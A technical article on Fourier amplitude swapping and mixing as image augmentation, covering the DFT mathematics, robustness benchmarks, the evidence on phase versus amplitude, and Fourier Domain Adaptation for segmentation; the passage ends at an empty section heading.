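# Fourier amplitude mixing and amplitude-phase recombination as image augmentation

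## Fourier amplitude, phase and the tests of robustness

Fourier amplitude mixing and amplitude-phase recombination are data augmentation methods for image recognition. Data augmentation means training a neural network on altered copies of its images (flipped, cropped, recoloured) to make the training data more varied. These two methods split an image into waves of different frequencies, change the strength of the waves but not their positions, and add them back together. The new image keeps the original's label.

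The methods assume that the positions of the waves, or phase, carry the outline and layout of an object, while their strengths, or amplitude, carry texture, lighting and style. If so, a network trained on the same phase with many different amplitudes should rely less on style. It should then cope better with fog or sensor noise, or with drawings when it has been trained only on photographs.

### An image as a sum of waves

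Take a greyscale image with H rows and W columns, and write x(h, w) for the brightness of the pixel in row h and column w. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites this grid of numbers as a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel stripes with its own spacing and direction. Two whole numbers label a wave: u counts its cycles from top to bottom of the image, and v its cycles from side to side. Each wave gets a coefficient:

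F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W))

The sum runs over every pixel, and i is the square root of −1. Since e^(−iθ) equals cos θ − i sin θ, the formula amounts to laying a cosine wave and a sine wave over the image and measuring how well each one matches. The cosine match gives the real part of the coefficient, R, and the sine match gives the imaginary part, I, with its sign reversed. The amplitude and phase follow from these:

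A(u, v) = √(R² + I²)

P(u, v) = the angle of the point (R, I), measured from the positive real axis

The amplitude A and phase P together give the coefficient, F = A · e^(iP). The amplitudes of all the coefficients form the amplitude spectrum, and the angles form the phase spectrum. Papers usually write the phase as arctan(I/R), which is slightly imprecise. (R, I) and (−R, −I) have the same ratio but angles that differ by π, so code has to keep track of the signs of R and I.

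Brayer, in *Introduction to Fourier Transforms for Image Processing*, sums up the division of labour: magnitude tells "how much" of a frequency component is present, and phase tells "where" it is. His illustration is a pair of striped images, identical except that one sits half a cycle to the side of the other. Their amplitude spectra are the same and only their phases differ. MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, has the general rule. Shifting an image multiplies each coefficient by a factor of size one, which alters every phase in proportion to the wave's frequency and no amplitude at all. (Pixels that fall off one edge have to come back in at the opposite one.)

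The coefficient F(0, 0) belongs to a wave with no cycles, which is a uniform grey. Its exponent is zero everywhere, so the coefficient is the sum of all the pixels, or the mean brightness times the number of pixels. Some authors, including MIT's lecturers, divide by the number of pixels in the forward transform, which makes F(0, 0) the mean itself. The formula above omits that division, so the inverse transform, which turns coefficients back into pixels, has to include it.

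Low frequencies are waves with few cycles, which form the broad gradations of an image, such as a bright sky over dark ground. High frequencies supply fine detail and sharp edges. The highest-frequency wave a pixel grid can represent alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Programs usually rearrange the spectrum so that F(0, 0) is in the centre and frequency increases outwards, so "the centre of the spectrum" means the low frequencies. Amplitude tends to fall steeply away from the centre. In the sample photograph on the *Fourier Transform* page of the University of Edinburgh's online image processing reference, the zero-frequency term is so much larger than the rest that everything else looks black unless the spectrum is shown on a logarithmic scale.

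The Fourier transform treats an image as one tile in an endlessly repeating pattern, as Brayer explains, so a mismatch between the left and right borders, or the top and bottom ones, acts as a sharp edge. These edges appear as a cross in the amplitude spectrum. An amplitude spectrum taken from another image therefore contains traces of that image's borders as well as its texture.

*A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same Fourier transform to the red, green and blue channels independently, so a colour image has three amplitude spectra and three phase spectra.

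### The formula the methods share

Call the image that keeps its phase and label the content image, and the image that lends its amplitude the donor image. Nearly every method in the family then has the form

new image = inverse transform of [ new amplitude · e^(i · content phase) ], with the content image's label

and the methods differ mainly in where the new amplitude comes from. In an amplitude swap, the donor's amplitude replaces all or part of the content image's. An amplitude mix takes a weighted average instead, (1 − λ) times the content amplitude plus λ times the donor amplitude, with λ between 0 and 1. Other methods use no donor and perturb the content image's own amplitude. (Xu and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign. Combined with their own forward transform, that would rotate the picture by 180 degrees, so the plus sign is the one to use.)

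Combining one image's amplitudes with another's phases produces a real-valued image, even though the inverse transform generally returns complex numbers. When an image consists of real numbers, its coefficients at (u, v) and (−u, −v) have equal amplitudes and opposite phases, so the imaginary parts of the two waves cancel when added. Because the donor and content images are both real, the donor's amplitudes are equal across each pair and the content image's phases are opposite, so the imaginary parts still cancel after the swap. A partial swap also produces a real image as long as it takes both members of each pair, as a square centred on zero frequency does. Independent random noise on every amplitude would break the symmetry. Even when the new pixel values are real, they can fall outside the range 0 to 255 because the formula does not limit them.

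A signal of four samples is short enough to work by hand. Let the content signal be [4, 1, 0, 1] and the donor [1, 7, 1, 1]. With four samples, the waves multiply the signal by these factors before summing:

- frequency 0: 1, 1, 1, 1
- frequency 1: 1, −i, −1, i
- frequency 2: 1, −1, 1, −1
- frequency 3: 1, i, −1, −i

For the content signal the coefficients are 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6, then 4 − i − 0 + i = 4, then 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, and finally 4 + i − 0 − i = 4. All four are positive real numbers, so the amplitudes are [6, 4, 2, 4] and every phase is zero. The donor's coefficients are 10, −6i, −6 and 6i. Its amplitudes are [10, 6, 6, 6], with phases of 0, −90, 180 and 90 degrees. (The third coefficient shows the trouble with a plain arctangent: I/R is zero there, yet the phase is 180 degrees.)

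Recombination puts the donor's amplitudes on the content signal's phases. Those phases are zero, so the new coefficients are just 10, 6, 6 and 6. The inverse transform uses the same factors with the sign of i reversed, and divides by four:

- sample 0: (10 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 7
- sample 1: (10 + 6i − 6 − 6i)/4 = 1
- sample 2: (10 − 6 + 6 − 6)/4 = 1
- sample 3: (10 − 6i − 6 + 6i)/4 = 1

| Phase from | Amplitude from | Result |
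|---|---|---|
| content | content | 4, 1, 0, 1 |
| donor | donor | 1, 7, 1, 1 |
| content | donor | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
| donor | content | 1, 4, 1, 0 |

The peak stays in the first position, as in the content signal, but has the donor's height of 7. The last row shows the opposite exchange, which puts a peak of height 4 at the position of the donor's peak.

Changing only the zero-frequency amplitude, from 6 to the donor's 10, gives [5, 2, 1, 2]. This is the content signal with 1 added to every value, so its mean now matches the donor's. In a colour image with ordinary non-negative pixel values, the same replacement in each channel transfers the donor's overall brightness and colour cast. An amplitude mix with λ = 0.5 gives [5.5, 1, 0.5, 1], halfway between the content signal and the full swap. With the phase fixed, the inverse transform is linear in the amplitude, so an amplitude mix of two images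 is also a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of the content image and its fully swapped version.

However, the full swap lost the dip at the content signal's third sample, since [7, 1, 1, 1] has no dip. Amplitude therefore carried part of the shape, even in an example chosen for its neatness.

### Domain shift, corruptions and how to score them

Networks do worse on images that differ systematically from their training images. Researchers study several versions of this problem, which differ in the images an augmentation can use.

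A domain is a set of images with a common source or look, such as photographs, sketches or frames from a video game. Domain adaptation means training for one known target domain from which some images are available. *FDA* (Yang and Soatto, 2020) addresses the unsupervised form, in which the source images have labels and the target images don't. Target images can still serve as donors, since a donor needs no label. Domain generalization is harder because the network trains on one or more source domains and must work on a target domain it has never seen, so every donor has to come from the sources. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) argues that generalization is also the more valuable problem, because some target domains are too sparse to supply the images that adaptation requires.

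Li and colleagues introduced PACS, the standard small test of domain generalization. It has 9,991 images in four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Each domain in turn is held out as the target while the network trains on the other three. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of training on photos, art paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches. Papers usually report the four accuracies and their average. Xu and colleagues choose which version of the trained network to test by its accuracy on held-back source images, so that the target domain doesn't influence the choice. The baseline is an ordinary network trained on all the source domains pooled together. Li and colleagues found it surprisingly strong, as good as or better than the specialised methods that existed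 then.

Common corruptions are a different kind of shift. The objects and the style of photography stay the same and the image quality drops. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

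- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Researchers are asked not to train on these corruptions, so that the score reflects robustness to kinds of damage the network has not seen. The score is an average over a fixed list, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, in which an attacker tailors a small change to one classifier. A method can do well on either measure and poorly on the other.

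Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Then

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7 after standard training. That figure does not mean that ResNet-50 gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. It means that its errors average about three quarters of AlexNet's, ranging from 57% under changed brightness to 89% under frosted-glass blur.

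A model's mCE can fall simply because the model is a better classifier overall, and so makes fewer errors on damaged images too. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the extra error that corruption adds, they found negligible improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. So mCE should be reported alongside clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on the ordinary test set. Small differences between papers may also not be meaningful, since research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

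CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions to the 10,000 test images of two smaller datasets, which have 10 and 100 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) averages the error rates on these test sets without dividing by AlexNet's. Under standard training, its four network designs averaged 29.0% error on CIFAR-10-C and 55.6% on CIFAR-100-C. This plain average is often called mCE too, but it isn't comparable to the mCE on ImageNet-C, which is a ratio to AlexNet's errors.

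### From signal processing to augmentation

Interest in phase is much older than these benchmarks. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) showed that an image rebuilt from its phase alone stays recognisable. They already called the importance of phase well known, citing a 1975 article on image filters and a 1978 textbook. They wanted to use phase to repair blurred pictures. A symmetrical blur can change an image's amplitudes while leaving its phases intact, so they combined the blurred image's phase with the average amplitude of many other images. This is the same computation as an amplitude swap, but they used it to restore images rather than to augment training data.

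Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, worked out conditions under which phase alone determines a signal. They also found similar conditions for amplitude alone, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that phase holds the content. Oppenheim and Lim (1981) reviewed the evidence from images, speech and crystallography in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*.

Nearly four decades later, Yang and Soatto turned the exchange into a training method. Their Fourier Domain Adaptation (FDA) gives labelled source images the low-frequency amplitude of unlabelled target images. Two methods for cases without a known target followed in 2021. Xu and colleagues, who name FDA as their inspiration, mixed amplitudes between source images and added a loss that rewards consistent predictions. They call the combination the Fourier Augmented Co-Teacher (FACT). In *Amplitude-Phase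 Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues used full amplitude swaps in ordinary classifier training, a method they call APR, and included common corruptions among their main tests.

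## Whether phase carries shape and amplitude carries style

Papers on these methods often treat three claims as one: that people recognise images by their phase, that amplitude holds only style, and that ordinary networks rely too much on amplitude. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people might recognise images by phase even if amplitude also held a good deal of information about the object, and how people see does not determine what a trained network uses.

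### Recognising images by phase

The classic evidence comes from *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, in which Oppenheim and Lim rebuilt one photograph in several ways. When they kept its amplitudes and set every phase to zero, nothing recognisable remained. When they kept its phases and set every amplitude to one, the main features were visible against a noisy background. The picture looked more natural when they combined those phases with the average amplitudes of five unrelated images. They also swapped the amplitudes of two photographs, and each hybrid looked like the photograph that had supplied its phases.

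Likewise, a recorded spoken sentence stays intelligible when rebuilt from its phase alone, but not from its amplitude alone. In 1961, Srinivasan found a similar effect in crystallography by combining the phases of one crystal structure with the amplitudes of a quite different one. The peaks in the result lay closer to the atoms of the structure that had supplied the phases.

Oppenheim and Lim explain why a picture stays recognisable when its phase is kept and every amplitude is set to one. This change divides each Fourier coefficient by its own amplitude. In pictures and speech, amplitudes fall as frequency rises, so the division strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones. That sharpens lines and edges without moving them, and their positions are much of what makes a picture recognisable.

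They considered this account incomplete and gave counterexamples. It requires the amplitude spectrum to be fairly smooth. The resonances that identify a steady vowel appear as peaks in its amplitude spectrum, so the phase-only version loses them. A signal whose phases are all zero loses even more, because its phase-only version is a single spike. The four-sample content signal worked through earlier, [4, 1, 0, 1], has all-zero phases, and setting its amplitudes to one turns it into [1, 0, 0, 0].

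The importance of phase also depends on the size of the transform. Phase dominates when the transform covers a whole sentence or picture, but Oppenheim and Lim point out that it is relatively unimportant in short stretches of speech. For images, the extreme case is a patch of one pixel. Its transform has a single term, whose amplitude is the pixel's brightness and whose phase is zero, so the amplitudes of all the patches together make up the entire image. The augmentations in this family transform the whole image, where phase matters most, but the first layers of a convolutional network process windows only a few pixels wide. What holds for whole-image phase may not hold for what those layers compute.

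In *A Demonstration of the Visual Importance and Flexibility of Spatial-Frequency Amplitude* (1982), Piotrowski and Campbell manipulated pictures of common objects and concluded that a visual system could recognise them from very few phase relationships. Natural images remained recognisable even when their phases were rounded to a handful of angles. But Piotrowski and Campbell also gave an example in which certain phase relationships hinder or prevent recognition. Shuffling the phases among the frequencies makes a picture impossible to recognise, according to *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images* (2003), a conference poster on spotting animals in manipulated scenes.

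The answer also depends on the picture. In *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000) added random shifts to the phases of natural scenes, then blended the disturbed version into the centre of the original to test whether the centre stood out to viewers. Shifts averaging roughly 22 degrees were invisible in one scene and obvious in another. The amplitudes were identical throughout, so only phase could explain the difference. They also reviewed earlier experiments, including one by Tadmor and Tolhurst from 1993, which implied that the relative importance of amplitude and phase depends on the image's exact phase spectrum, contrary to the stronger view that amplitude hardly matters for recognition.

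Repeating patterns are the clearest exception. *Amplitude swapping*, a documentation page for the image-analysis package ImagePhaseCongruency, demonstrates the exchange and cautions that amplitude can dominate phase in textures whose amplitude is concentrated at a few frequencies. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, a study of symmetry perception, reports that when a pattern contains only two copies of a motif, its structure follows the phase. As the number of copies grows, the structure becomes easier to see in the image that received the amplitude, and a perfectly regular pattern follows the amplitude entirely. Mirror-symmetric and radial patterns stay with the phase. It makes sense that regular repetition follows the amplitude, because it puts most of the energy into a few frequencies, which set the pattern's spacing.

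The claim that phase carries shape holds for most photographs, provided the transform covers the whole image. It is least reliable for objects such as fences, honeycombs and woven cloth, which are identified largely by their repeating patterns. Swapping the amplitude of a honeycomb image may remove much of that pattern while leaving the label unchanged.

### What amplitude holds besides style

Xu and colleagues, who developed the amplitude-mixing method FACT, tested the second claim on PACS, the set of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They made phase-only copies of the images by setting the amplitude to a constant, and amplitude-only copies by setting the phase to a constant. They then trained networks from scratch on one domain at a time and compared each with a network trained on the ordinary images. The changes in accuracy from phase-only training, in percentage points, were:

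| Tested on | Trained on photo | Trained on art | Trained on cartoon | Trained on sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | −4.68 | −5.35 | −11.53 | +10.66 |
| Art painting | +3.16 | +1.28 | +0.29 | +14.56 |
| Cartoon | +4.07 | +5.97 | −4.08 | +21.26 |
| Sketch | +2.38 | +15.87 | +18.55 | −1.09 |

Phase-only training did better in 11 of the 16 pairs. It did worse on photos for three of the four training domains. Xu and colleagues conjecture that good performance on photos may need some amplitude information, so their own method perturbs the amplitude instead of discarding it.

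Phase-only training gained an average of 13.9 points on the six pairs that cross between sketches and another domain, but lost an average of 0.6 points on the six that cross between photos, art paintings and cartoons. Almost all the evidence in this experiment that phase carries over to new domains therefore comes from pairs that involve sketches.

A second measurement suggests why. Xu and colleagues compared phase-only images with the output of two standard edge detectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images match apart from their overall strength. The similarity was 0.790 with the Sobel detector and 0.914 with the Laplacian. The two detectors' outputs had a similarity of 0.873 to each other, so phase-only images were closer to Laplacian edge maps than Sobel edge maps were. Similarly, Oppenheim and colleagues wrote in 1979 that phase-only images often look like a high-pass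 filtered original (one with the low frequencies weakened) plus noise.

In natural images, amplitude falls approximately as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so setting every amplitude to one multiplies the strength of each wave by about f. The Laplacian multiplies it by about f². Both weaken the broad gradations and bring out the edges.

Xu and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that phase holds the visual structure of objects. It does support that, but it also suggests a more mundane explanation for the gains. An edge map of a photograph looks rather like a sketch, so removing the amplitude may help simply because it makes the other domains resemble line drawings. Training on Laplacian-filtered images would help separate the two explanations, because the filter emphasises edges while preserving many of the differences in amplitude between images.

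Amplitude-only training lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 pairs, by as much as 22 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that amplitude contains hardly any meaningful semantics, but the experiment does not support so strong a claim. The published figures are changes from a baseline, so they do not show whether the amplitude-only networks did better than chance. Amplitude-only images are also poorly suited to convolutional networks. When every phase is zero, the waves all peak at the same point, and the image becomes a small bright patch on a dark background, with few of the local patterns these networks rely on. The networks could therefore fail even if the amplitude spectrum did separate the classes.

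A fairer test gives the amplitudes to a classifier directly. *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) describes a 2001 model by Oliva and Torralba that sorted pictures into eight kinds of scene from amplitude alone, with no information about where in the picture anything was. It was right 86% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Adding rough locations raised its accuracy only to 92%. Amplitude therefore held most of the information the model needed, even though scenes such as a coast and a city street differ in more than style.

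The evidence that people use this information is weaker. Loschky and Larson cite an experiment in which a preview of a scene sped up viewers' categorisation by only 15 to 18 milliseconds, though a preview with randomised phases worked as well as an intact one.

Scenes are easier to recognise from amplitude than objects are. The lines of a building or a horizon run across much of the picture and strongly affect its spectrum, while a dog in the middle of a photo contributes to the spectrum along with everything behind it. In object recognition, an amplitude swap probably removes some information about the setting, which helps if that information would cause errors in the new domain and hurts otherwise.

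The claim also fails in the other direction, because phase carries some texture. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) set out the mathematics for images whose statistics are the same everywhere, as they roughly are in a close-up of cloth. In such images, the amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels vary together, and only the phases carry relations among larger groups of pixels. Two textures can have the same pairwise relations but differ in the relations among larger groups.

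Ricci and colleagues tested this with patches of cotton and lace. They gave one class the amplitudes of the other, so that the two differed only in phase, and a small network still learned to tell them apart. An amplitude swap would preserve the texture information in the phase, so a network trained on swapped images could still use it.

The two spectra are also less separate than the formula suggests. Oppenheim and Lim describe a procedure that recovers an image's amplitudes from its phases. It starts from the phases with every amplitude set to one, transforms back to pixels, and sets everything outside the known borders of the image to zero. It then transforms forward, restores the correct phases, and repeats. After 50 rounds, a 128-by-128 picture looked the same as the original. The procedure needs accurate phases from a transform larger than the image, so it does not apply directly to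 an augmentation that transforms the image at its own size. Still, the right set of phases can determine the whole picture except for its overall brightness, so it is hard to argue that phase excludes style.

Recent papers nonetheless repeat the premise as settled. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift*, write that semantic content lies mainly in the phase and style in the low-frequency and amplitude components. Their task was to sort unlabelled images, some from an unfamiliar domain, into known and new categories. Randomly swapping amplitudes could make training unstable and hinder learning on the unfamiliar domain. Feng and Ge suggest that the swaps may distort the structure or semantic content of images from that domain, which could not happen if amplitude held only style.

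### Which spectrum networks follow

Chen and colleagues, who developed amplitude-phase recombination (APR), introduced the third claim with an example. They combined the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle image with the phase of a revolver image. People still see a revolver, but the convolutional network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle. They also showed four more pairs of small images, some from CIFAR-10 and some from a set of house-number photographs that the network had not trained on. When they swapped the amplitudes, the predictions swapped too.

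Chen and colleagues selected these pairs, so the pairs show that a network can follow amplitude but not how often it does. The main example, a finished jigsaw puzzle, is also unusually favourable because its grid of interlocking pieces resembles the repeating textures for which amplitude can dominate even to the human eye.

Their larger experiment used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They kept either the whole amplitude spectrum or only its low, intermediate or high frequencies, did the same with the phase spectrum, and trained a network on each pairing. Networks did best when the amplitude and phase covered the same band. Accuracy also varied over a wider range when the amplitude changed than when the phase did, so Chen and colleagues infer that networks depend more on amplitude.

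The design cannot establish which spectrum an ordinary network uses when it sees both amplitude and phase intact. Each network learned from altered images, so its accuracy measures how much it can extract from such images when nothing else is available.

The filtering also affects the two spectra unequally. Chen and colleagues replaced each entry the filter removed with the number one. In the phase spectrum, this moves a wave to an arbitrary position without changing its strength. In the amplitude spectrum, it reduces a low-frequency wave, whose amplitude is normally far greater than one, to almost nothing. The phase of such a weak wave has almost no effect on the image, so removing low-frequency amplitude removes the phase information too. Amplitude would therefore look more important in this test regardless of what the network relied on.

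Chen and colleagues also compared 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with copies containing faint noise, and found that the high-frequency amplitudes of the two sets clearly differed. But noise also changes phase, especially in weak waves. If a wave has the coefficient 1 and noise adds 2i, the amplitude rises from 1 to 2.24 and the phase shifts from 0 to 63 degrees. A network that fails on noisy images could be failing because of either change.

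Their paper properly presents the claim as an assumption, but later work soon treated it as more certain. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) cites the revolver example as an indication that amplitude generally determines what convolutional networks predict.

A systematic count suggests the opposite. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports how often two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, assigned recombined images to the class of either parent. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other.

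| Network | Class of the phase image | Class of the amplitude image | Some other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

Both networks rarely predicted the class of the image that supplied the amplitude, though random guessing among 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, would match it only about 0.1% of the time. They predicted the class of the phase image more often, the transformer far more so. But each network most often predicted neither class (last column), and for ResNet-50, the convolutional network, this was the result in nearly all cases. The swap mostly left ResNet-50 unable to recognise either object.

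That suggests a more modest and probably true version of the third claim, in which ordinary networks need roughly normal amplitudes to use the phase. Unlike people, they are fragile when the amplitude changes. Training on altered amplitudes could fix this, even though the networks never used the amplitude to identify the class.

A second experiment in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* is less useful than it looks. It reduces either all the amplitudes or all the phases by the same percentage, and both networks are more sensitive to the phase. ViT-B still reached 85.6% accuracy with 90% of the amplitude gone. But multiplying every amplitude by 0.1 multiplies every pixel by 0.1, which darkens the picture without changing the relative strengths of its waves. Shrinking the phases by the same percentage moves the waves relative to one another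 and scrambles the picture.

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, made the exchange inside the network. At a chosen layer, where each image is represented by a grid of numbers, the method combines the magnitudes from one image with the signs from another, then runs the remaining layers. The signs serve as phase because a real number can only have a phase of 0 degrees (plus) or 180 degrees (minus). For a network that computes with complex numbers, Yıldırım exchanged the angles. The test used 2,488 pairs of images from 100 ImageNet classes and four networks: ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and two smaller designs that filter images in the Fourier domain.

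By the last block of layers, the prediction followed the image that supplied the signs or angles 91% of the time in ViT-B/16, 88% in ResNet-50 and about 75% in the smaller networks. Yıldırım also gave every image the same average sizes in place of its own. ViT-B/16 stayed above 90% accuracy and the smaller networks near their usual 78%. Randomising the phases instead cut accuracy to about 2%, compared with 1% for guessing.

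Each ResNet-50 block ends by setting negative values to zero, which leaves no signs to exchange, so the 88% comes from exchanges made just before that step. After that step, the information is in the magnitudes, and replacing them with averages reduced accuracy almost to chance. A convolutional network can therefore depend heavily on magnitude at one point in its computation and on sign one step earlier.

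Yıldırım describes the several kinds of phase as related but not identical. The sign of a number deep inside a network, for instance, is different from the position of a wave in an image. The experiment closest to the augmentation exchanged Fourier phases between the feature maps of ResNet-50, the grids of numbers that its layers pass on. In exchanges near the second block, about 70% of predictions followed the image that supplied the phase. This result fits poorly with the view that convolutional networks neglect phase.

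With the same exchange on raw pixels, only about 14% of the smaller networks' predictions matched the image that supplied the phase. Yıldırım concludes that the networks build the phase code themselves rather than inherit it from the pixels. The other 86% can include any number of predictions that matched neither source image, so the low figure does not show that the networks followed the amplitude.

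The original claim still looks right early in training. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell cotton from lace and tested it repeatedly on patches whose phases they had exchanged between the two classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about as well on these patches as on the originals, so it was using only the amplitude. Later it did worse on the exchanged patches than on the originals, because it had started to use the phase as well. Networks seem to learn amplitude first and phase second, so one that stops learning early, or has an easy task, might rely on amplitude more than a fully trained ImageNet model does.

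Ricci and colleagues explain the order with a theory of a single artificial neuron that has to separate two classes with the same average brightness and the same pairwise correlations, so that only the phases differ. If the amplitude spectrum is flat and the input has N pixels, they prove that standard training needs on the order of N³ examples, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of pixels multiplies the requirement by about eight. If the amplitudes fall off with frequency, as they do in natural images, they conjecture that the requirement grows only a little faster than N, provided the informative wave is among the strong ones.

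Experiments with a ResNet-18 on ten broad ImageNet classes agreed with this. Flattening the amplitudes delayed learning. Learning started sooner when every image had the same average amplitudes, which kept their natural fall-off with frequency but contained nothing to distinguish the classes. This is a practical reason to take amplitudes from real images, as swapping and mixing do, instead of setting them to a constant. A natural amplitude spectrum makes the phase easier to learn, even when the spectrum comes from a different image.

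## Swapping low-frequency amplitude toward a known target domain

Yang and Soatto designed Fourier Domain Adaptation (FDA), their low-frequency amplitude swap, for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. Labelling real photographs pixel by pixel is slow, but a video game can supply the labels almost automatically. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) report in *Pulling Target to Source* that GTA5, a set of 24,966 street scenes from *Grand Theft Auto V*, took 49 hours to label. But a network trained on game images does worse on photographs of real streets.

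The usual test takes its labelled source images from either GTA5 or SYNTHIA, which has 9,400 images of a virtual city. The target is Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. The model trains on 2,975 Cityscapes images without their labels and is tested on another 500.

The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labels assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over classes, as a percentage. Every class counts equally, so a rare class such as train affects the score as much as road does.

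### The procedure and its window

FDA prepares each training image in five steps:

1. Draw a labelled source image and an unlabelled target image at random.
2. Transform each colour channel of both images and separate amplitude from phase.
3. Replace the source amplitude with the target amplitude inside a rectangle centred on zero frequency.
4. Combine the new amplitude with the source phase and transform back.
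5. Train the segmentation network on the result, using the source image's labels.

Nothing in the swap itself has to be learned. A single number, β, sets the size of the rectangle. With frequencies u and v counted from the centre, the mask and the new amplitude are

M(u, v) = 1 if |u| ≤ βH and |v| ≤ βW, and 0 otherwise

new amplitude = M · target amplitude + (1 − M) · source amplitude

For an image of 512 by 1024 pixels, the size Yang and Soatto trained on, β = 0.01 gives βH = 5.12 and βW = 10.24. The rectangle therefore runs from −5 to 5 vertically and from −10 to 10 horizontally, and contains 11 by 21 coefficients, or 231 out of 524,288.

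| β | Coefficients swapped per channel | Share of spectrum | Shortest horizontal or vertical wave affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 × 21 | 0.04% | about 100 pixels |
| 0.05 | 51 × 103 | 1.0% | about 20 pixels |
| 0.09 | 93 × 185 | 3.3% | about 11 pixels |

The last column follows from the formula, because a wave with βH cycles in H pixels repeats every 1/β pixels. Yang and Soatto point out that β does not depend on image size. The size of the objects affected does, however. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall is well below the scale of the swap at β = 0.01, and enlarging the image tenfold would bring the same pedestrian within it. (They also describe β = 1 as the full swap, but frequencies only extend to half the image size in each direction, so the formula already covers the whole spectrum at β = 0.5.)

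Implementations differ in the shape of the window. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images, sets both sides of the window from the image's shorter dimension and reports a swapped region of 6 by 6 coefficients. An even-sided square cannot be symmetrical about zero frequency, so some components along its edge have their amplitudes swapped while their partners at the opposite frequency do not, and the inverse transform is no longer exactly real. The benchmark's code keeps only the real part, which in effect averages the two images' amplitudes for those edge components.

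### Why only low frequencies, and what goes wrong

Differences between cameras and lighting mostly affect an image's zero and low frequencies, which carry its broad gradations. *HOT* (2026), a method for measuring a person's pulse from video, uses FDA because it attributes the differences between its datasets mainly to illumination and to how cameras respond to colour. Amplitudes are also largest at zero and low frequencies, so changing a few hundred coefficients can visibly recolour a scene.

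High-frequency amplitude depends more than low-frequency amplitude on the particular edges and textures in the donor. This is a bigger problem for segmentation than for classification, because each pixel has its own label. A picture of a dog with a slightly blurred outline can still be correctly labelled "dog", but if the edge of a kerb moves or fades, the labels next to it are wrong.

Yang and Soatto found that a larger β brings the image closer to the target's appearance but adds visible artefacts, and they kept β at or below 0.15.

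One cause of artifacts is mismatched fine structure. Every wave covers the whole image, and a smooth area such as the sky stays smooth only because thousands of waves cancel there. In the donor image, the amplitudes and phases together produced this cancellation. When the donor's amplitudes are combined with the source's phases, the waves no longer fully cancel, and the remainder appears as ripples or faint texture.

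The hard edge of the window can add ringing (faint, repeated echoes beside an outline). *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) removed low frequencies from driving images with a box-shaped mask, which caused ringing, so it switched to a filter with a gradual edge. FDA replaces low-frequency amplitudes instead of removing them, so the jump in amplitude at the boundary is usually smaller, but a gradual edge should help there too.

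In a street scene, the mismatch between bright sky at the top border and dark road at the bottom border contributes to the cross in the amplitude spectrum. FDA's window always includes the middle of that cross, and changing the relative amplitudes there can make brightness spill from one border to the opposite one.

Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 255, as ShadowTransfer does, changes the phase that the method is supposed to preserve. For example, suppose the source is the four-sample signal [0, 7, 1, 2], whose zero-frequency amplitude is 10, and a darker donor has a zero-frequency amplitude of 6. Swapping only that amplitude subtracts 1 from every sample and gives [−1, 6, 0, 1]. The coefficient at frequency 1 is still −1 − 5i, with a phase of about −101 degrees. Clipping the negative sample to zero gives [0, 6, 0, 1] and changes that coefficient to −5i, which has a phase of −90 degrees,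 a shift of about 11 degrees.

### Using the target images twice

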